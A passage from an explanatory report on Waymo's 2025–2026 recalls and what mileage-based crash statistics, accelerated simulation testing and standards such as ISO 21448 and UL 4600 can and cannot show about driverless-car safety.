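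The counts before and after the June update are similar. Waymo's filing lists 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and there were 11 incidents in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. This is clear evidence that the update did not solve the problem, but it may still have had some effect, because Waymo had more cars by the autumn and the filings do not include the freeway mileage for either period. The definitions also differ, since the earlier filing concerned roadworks and the later one covers closed lanes.

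Twelve of the 13 spring incidents happened on two days, probably because several cars with the same software reached the same closures. An engineer who counts them as 13 separate failures could therefore overestimate how many different layouts they cover, and a fix based on them might work for only a few layouts.

### California's restriction and the November recalls

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11, 2026. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered roadworks where workers and equipment were present. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department said the latest incidents happened after restrictions and corrective actions in response to incidents on May 18.

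Waymo replied that the incident on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. It also paused freeway operations in its other markets to evaluate the cars' performance, but planned to continue tests with a trained specialist on board (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Before the pause, the cars had used freeways in five of the company's 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

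On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, one of them over closed freeway lanes. The company was still working on a permanent remedy, and Rivers reports that it is keeping its cars off freeways for now. This reliably prevents the failure, but it also stops Waymo from gaining driverless freeway experience it could learn from.

The other recall concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished installing an update to address this on November 6, too recently to tell from the cars' record on public roads whether it works.

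This case closely resembles Koopman's example of the road worker with a stop sign. The car has to stay stopped until it receives a new instruction, even if a passing lorry hides the person who gave the last one. A data set could contain thousands of recordings of clearly visible officers and still have too few in which the officer disappears from view for a few seconds. That may have happened here, but a model that does not retain earlier instructions would fail the same way however many such examples it was trained on.

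### How many vehicles the recalls covered

News reports give different numbers of recalled Waymo cars mainly because they describe different recalls. The figures in the first three rows come from Waymo's filings, and the November figures come from Rivers.

| Recall | Subject | Software generation | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | School buses | Fifth | 3,067 |
| Spring 2026 | Flooded roads | Fifth and sixth | 3,791 |
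| June 2026 | Freeway roadworks | Fifth, if capable of driverless freeway driving | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | Fifth and sixth | 4,488 |
| November 2026 | Traffic direction by hand | Fifth and sixth | 4,488 |

The figures of 3,871 and 4,488 are both correct, but the difference of 617 vehicles does not measure how much the fleet grew between June and November, because the June recall left out sixth-generation cars. Both figures count vehicles with the affected software, not vehicles that misbehaved. The 13 roadworks entries in the June filing involved at most 13 of the 3,871 cars.

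### Familiar situations and narrow repairs

School buses, roadworks, heavy rain and police officers are familiar to human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, so the company had many chances to record at least school buses and roadworks. If its training data had gaps, they were more likely in particular combinations and sequences of events than in whole categories of object.

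In several cases the car correctly slowed for the school bus, the flood or the officer, but then moved on when it should have stayed where it was. A monitor that detects only unfamiliar objects would not prevent this, because the objects may be familiar and the car may have identified them correctly. Engineers also need tests that continue until the car moves again, because a test that ended once the car had stopped for the bus would have counted the encounter as a success.

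The repairs that changed the software's behaviour did not always generalise, partly because the same visible failure can have several causes. Suppose a third of illegal school-bus passes come from a wrong priority, a third from failing to recognise the signals and a third from mistakes by remote assistants. Fixing the first cause completely would still leave two-thirds of the violations. Adding training examples would help mainly with the second cause, and only if the new examples covered the arrangements that the cars fail to recognise.

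To establish that missing examples caused one of these failures, investigators would need to know how many comparable scenes the training data contained. They would also need to retrain the same model with more of those scenes and check that the failure became less common in new scenes of that kind. The recall filings for these cases contain neither the number of scenes nor the results of such a test.

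The cases are also not a representative sample of failures. The violations in Austin came to light because the district had put cameras on its buses, and Waymo appears so often partly because it runs a large driverless fleet under public scrutiny. A company with fewer cars or fewer cameras nearby could have the same weaknesses without a comparable public record. The recalls do not show how safe Waymo's cars are overall, which depends on crash rates over all their driving.

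## What test miles, crash records and safety standards can show

A recall describes one kind of failure, but regulators and passengers also need to know how often a car will cause harm overall, including in situations nobody has listed. A mileage record can put an upper limit on that rate without identifying the causes, though more miles are needed when the harm is rarer.

### The rule of three

Suppose every mile has the same small probability p of a death, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then

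(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

Statisticians rule out a value of p at 95% confidence if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3. The upper limit on p is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A fleet with no deaths in 100 million miles could still have a true rate of up to three deaths per 100 million miles.

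According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half*, the US death rate was 1.02 per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. To rule out a higher rate than that, a fleet would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND did the same calculation with the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 mph.

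The new figure is higher largely because it covers only half a year. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities for the First Half* gives a 2013 rate of 1.05 for January to June and 1.10 for the whole year. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) also gives 1.10 for the whole of 2025. At that rate, the distance needed is 273 million miles, so it has hardly changed.

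A car that is safer than human drivers can still fail the test of driving 294 million miles without a death. The chance of passing is only 22% for a car with half the human death rate and 74% for a car with a tenth of it. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 465 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the rate Kalra and Paddock used.

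### What an update or a new city does to the calculation

The calculation assumes that p stays constant. But p is an average over the deployment distribution for one version of the software, so it can change whenever the distribution or the software changes.

Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. If an update in January 2026 had changed how the cars behave in potentially fatal situations, only the roughly 100 million miles driven in the first half of that year would be direct evidence about the new version. Even with no deaths in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be about three per 100 million miles, nearly three times the national rate.

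Earlier miles can still be relevant after an update. If engineers change only the passenger display, the old record still describes the car's braking. However, it can be hard to tell what else a change affects. In August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicts other road users' intentions, and the cars began driving on too early at school buses.

The same problem arises in a new city. Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in three of its cities, but the evidence is much weaker for some of them than for others. The table uses Waymo's figure for the human crash rate in each city.

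| City | Waymo's miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 2.8% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

The reduction compared with human drivers is 100% in each city, but in Atlanta a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same result.

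Insurers have to set prices for a new city before its record is long enough to rely on. Credibility weighting, the actuarial method named in the title of the 2026 pricing paper, usually combines the new record with an older or broader one and gives the new record more weight as it grows. The resulting estimate is usable, but in the first months it depends mostly on the assumption that the new city resembles the old ones.

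### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the longest driverless crash record that includes mileage. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways. The counts below follow from its published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation that treats the human rate as exact.

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
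|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent than for human drivers. The reduction was 86% for crashes that injured cyclists and 82% for those that injured motorcyclists. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

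The human rate comes from police reports and mileage estimates, weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Drivers leave about 32% of injury crashes unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the other two human rates.

Waymo's methods and earlier results have been peer reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2025) covers the first 56.7 million miles and reports no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The rate of such crashes with injuries was 96% lower than the human benchmark, with an interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo publishes the data behind its newer figures, so others can repeat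 the calculations.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, separately compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard, because companies must report even very minor contact. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its rate of these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with an interval of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

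The combined figure could be misleading if Waymo drove mostly in cities where human drivers crash often. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city gives a reduction of about 67%, so the mix of cities explains almost none of the difference.

The choice of human benchmark matters more within a city. For San Francisco, the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes raises its figure by a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because the IIHS study covers the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in both comparisons, by 76% in one and 90% in the other.

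Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison included only people driving recent models.

Injuries fell partly because some of the cars were empty. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, and 81% of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with occupied cars. Empty cars cannot explain the whole reduction, since airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by just as much.

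### What the total already counts

A crash rate includes crashes from every cause, so it includes those caused by missing training examples even if nobody has listed the unusual situations first. Waymo recorded 183 injury crashes in the first 271.3 million miles. Even if unfamiliar situations caused all of them, the rate would be 0.67 per million miles, less than a fifth of the human rate from all causes. This is the best evidence against the view that gaps in training data must make a driverless car more dangerous than a human driver.

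Other drivers probably caused many of those 183 crashes, 88 of which were rear-end collisions. The IIHS study recorded 15 two-vehicle rear-end collisions that met its reporting standard, and the Waymo car was behind in only two.

These rear-end crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but only about 17% of those expected at the human rate. Waymo's cars still had 48% fewer of them than expected at that rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a type of crash becomes a larger share of the total when it falls by less than the total does. A large share therefore does not show that Waymo's cars are hit from behind more often than other cars.

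The human benchmark is an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that a crash rate below this average does not by itself make a driverless car "safe". The comparison also applies only to Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other driverless-car companies do not publish the mileage that outsiders would need to calculate their crash rates.

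### What the total can miss

Injury rates do not count mistakes that injure nobody, such as Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes. Such mistakes can still give early warning of a serious crash.

The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data leave out human-driven vehicles that nothing touched. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's statistics exclude freeways, so they would have left out this crash even if the SUV had hit the Waymo.

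The record is also too short to show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate mainly because one death can involve several drivers. At that rate, we would expect Waymo's cars to have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026.

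Waymo's category for serious injuries and deaths contains only three crashes, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. A fleet with the human rate of fatal crashes would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, and Waymo says it has too few miles to test deaths separately. Some fatal crashes are also weak evidence about the software. For example, in January 2025, a speeding car hit a group of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died.

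Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but the reconstructions do not include crashes that only driving software would cause.

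Rare events that affect the whole fleet are the hardest to assess. The Poisson intervals assume that crashes are independent, which is reasonable for ordinary collisions but not for a defect that many cars share. Suppose an event that occurs once a decade on average, such as an earthquake, would lead to 50 serious crashes in one night. A six-year record would have a 55% chance of not including it, yet a single occurrence would offset nearly all of the 55 serious crashes that Waymo's cars have avoided compared with human drivers. A larger fleet would add miles faster but would not make the record more likely to include an earthquake.

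### Accelerated testing

A simulator can produce dangerous encounters much more often than real traffic does. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to challenge the car under test at critical moments and to drive normally the rest of the time. They removed the uneventful moments from the simulated drives so that the simulated drivers learned only from moments that mattered for safety. This method addresses the rarity of dangerous moments, the same problem Liu and Feng describe for driving models.

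Dangerous events are more common in the tests than on the road, so the results need correcting by importance weighting. If another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 100,000 real encounters, and the tested car crashes in 10% of those cases, the true crash rate is one per million encounters. If the simulator makes the cut-in happen in one of every ten encounters, 2,000 encounters will produce about 200 cut-ins and 20 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001, because cut-ins are 10,000 times as common in the test as on the road. The estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.0001/2,000, or one per million. Without the extra cut-ins, 2,000 encounters would almost certainly have produced no crashes.

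Feng and colleagues also tested a real automated car on closed tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. They report that their method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times as fast as testing in ordinary simulated traffic. If the same speedup applied to the 294 million miles, the distance would fall to between about 3,000 and 294,000 miles. This is only an indication of scale, because their evaluation measured crash rates and not deaths.

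Accelerated testing relies on a model of how often people do each thing in real traffic. If the model assumes that dangerous cut-ins happen once in 100,000 encounters when the true rate is once in 10,000, the weights are ten times too small, and so is the estimated crash rate. Running more tests makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. And if the model contains no road workers with hand-held stop signs, the simulator cannot make them more frequent. Accelerated testing therefore greatly reduces the amount of testing needed to measure known dangers, but its estimate doesn't include dangers outside the model.

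### How ISO 21448 treats unlisted situations

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though no part of the vehicle has broken. A related standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip. Under ISO 21448, engineers trace how an ordinary circumstance could lead to harm. Koopman's road worker provides an example:

1. **Triggering condition:** A worker wearing a plain rain jacket holds a stop sign on a loose pole.
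2. **Weakness:** The model has learned to recognise road workers by their high-visibility vests.
3. **Wrong output:** The software reports an ordinary stop sign and a pedestrian, so the planner proposes driving on after a brief stop.
4. **Hazard:** The car enters a single open lane that oncoming traffic is using.

Someone could then be hurt if a vehicle is coming and cannot stop in time. Engineers could add training examples of workers without vests, keep the car away from planned roadworks, or make it wait whenever a person is holding a sign. They would then have to test the change.

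The standard divides all possible scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous for this system.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a person leans on an ordinary stop sign, and tests show that the car responds correctly | Area 2: a worker without a vest holds the sign, and tests show that the car drives on |
| Unknown | Area 4: a strange object lies in the road, and the car would stop for it | Area 3: a passing lorry hides the worker, and the car would drive on, but nobody has considered this |

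Developers aim to shrink both hazardous areas. They can test each scenario on their list for area 2, but they have to search for those in area 3 with methods such as long test drives, randomly varied simulations and analysis of the system's weaknesses. When they find a hazardous scenario, it moves to area 2, and a successful fix moves it to area 1.

A software update can also turn a scenario the car used to handle correctly into a hazardous one, as with Waymo and school buses, so developers have to reassess the areas after each update.

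Before release, the developer must show that the residual risk is acceptable, including the risk from area 3. To do so, it sets an acceptance criterion and derives a validation target from it. For example, if the criterion allows one dangerous event of a certain kind per 10 million hours, the developer needs 30 million hours without such an event, according to the rule of three. Few companies can drive that many hours before launch, so they have to combine road tests with simulation and engineering arguments. ISO 21448 also requires them to monitor the system in service and respond to newly discovered hazards.

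### Requirements for data sets and safety cases

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds more detailed guidance for machine learning in road vehicles. Under it, engineers specify, design, check and maintain a data set much as they would a part of the car. They derive the data requirements from the system's safety requirements and analyse how errors or gaps in the data could lead to harm. They also consider, among other properties, whether the data are representative and complete enough for the purpose and whether the training and test sets are independent.

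A useful requirement for the road worker case might call for data showing workers with hand-held signs by day and at night, with and without high-visibility clothing, and at every distance from which the car must begin braking. An assessor can then check whether the data meet it. The specification does not give a universal coverage percentage, and engineers can only write requirements for circumstances they have thought of.

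UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers the whole argument for a vehicle's safety. Koopman led its development. The standard requires independent assessment and a safety case, a structured set of claims, each backed by reasoning and evidence. It also lists many topics that the developer must consider, to reduce the chance of an oversight.

A developer following UL 4600 also monitors measurements linked to particular claims. Suppose the developer claims in its safety case that the car stays stopped until a school bus folds in its stop arm. If cars in service pass buses with the arm still out more often than the stated limit, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt. Such monitoring can catch mistakes that injury statistics miss, but only if the developer made a suitable claim and the car, or somebody else, can detect the violation.

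Similarly, Waymo says it uses its safety framework and safety case to decide whether a software version is safe enough to release, and uses crash statistics after release to check that this process works.

### Rules for approving vehicles

These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Legal requirements differ mainly in how much a company has to show before its cars carry passengers.

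| Jurisdiction | Main rules | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping. The UN vehicle forum scheduled adoption of a broader regulation for June 2026. | Safe performance in specified tests and an audited safety process |
| European Union | Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers approval of fully automated vehicles. | No unreasonable risk, with reporting once the vehicle is in service |
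| United Kingdom | The Automated Vehicles Act became law in 2024. The government planned to bring it fully into effect in the second half of 2027. | Safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers |
| United States | There is no federal approval of driving software before sale. Some states require permits. | Compliance with federal vehicle standards, which the manufacturer certifies itself |
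| China | The government authorises individual models. It approved the first two cars for conditional automation in December 2025. | Performance within the roads and speeds named in the permit |

The British standard of a careful and competent driver is stricter than a comparison with average drivers, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. It is also harder to measure, since nobody records how many miles careful and competent drivers cover.

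In the United States, NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports, investigations and recalls after cars are on the road. Teoh and colleagues recommend that the agency also require companies to report mileage by month, location and type of operation. Regulators could then calculate each company's crash rate and notice sooner if a new city or a software update had raised it.

The EU AI Act contains the most direct legal requirement for representative data. Under Article 10, the training, validation and test sets of high-risk AI systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. But the article does not apply directly to driving software under the EU's vehicle-approval laws, because the Act exempts products covered by those laws from most of its requirements. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it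 writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. For now, manufacturers' duties concerning training data come from vehicle law, which is less explicit about them.

### The missing number for unknown hazards

None of the three standards sets a maximum probability for unknown hazardous situations. ISO 21448 requires the residual risk to be acceptable, but the developer proposes the criterion and argues that the system meets it. Two companies could therefore follow the same process and accept very different risks. An assessor can find mistakes in the developer's argument, but may have no better way than the developer to discover hazardous situations that both have overlooked.

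One reply is that a limit on total harm also covers harm from unknown causes. The EU regulation includes an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, this is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the current US rate. By the rule of three, verifying this before launch would take 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death. A developer would therefore have to rely mostly on simulation and argument, which are weakest for situations that nobody has listed.

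A company could also meet a separate limit on unknown kinds of hazard just by grouping hazards into broader categories. A limit on the probability of harm avoids this problem, but only experience on the road can directly test whether it is met.

The standards' defenders can also argue that a fixed number would give false confidence, while a duty to search for, monitor and correct hazards makes the car safer over time. This is persuasive if the company reacts before a newly discovered hazard has injured many people, but less so for a fleet-wide failure, because its first occurrence may already be a disaster.

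Regulators could still require companies to report how often their cars meet new kinds of hazardous situations, which companies are able to measure. The Good-Turing method estimates this rate from a log of events, provided that an outside body fixes the categories in advance. If the rate rose after an update or a move to a new city, regulators could require the company to slow its expansion until the rate fell again. This rule would tie the size of the fleet to the rate of new hazards, though it would not reveal what the next hazard will be.
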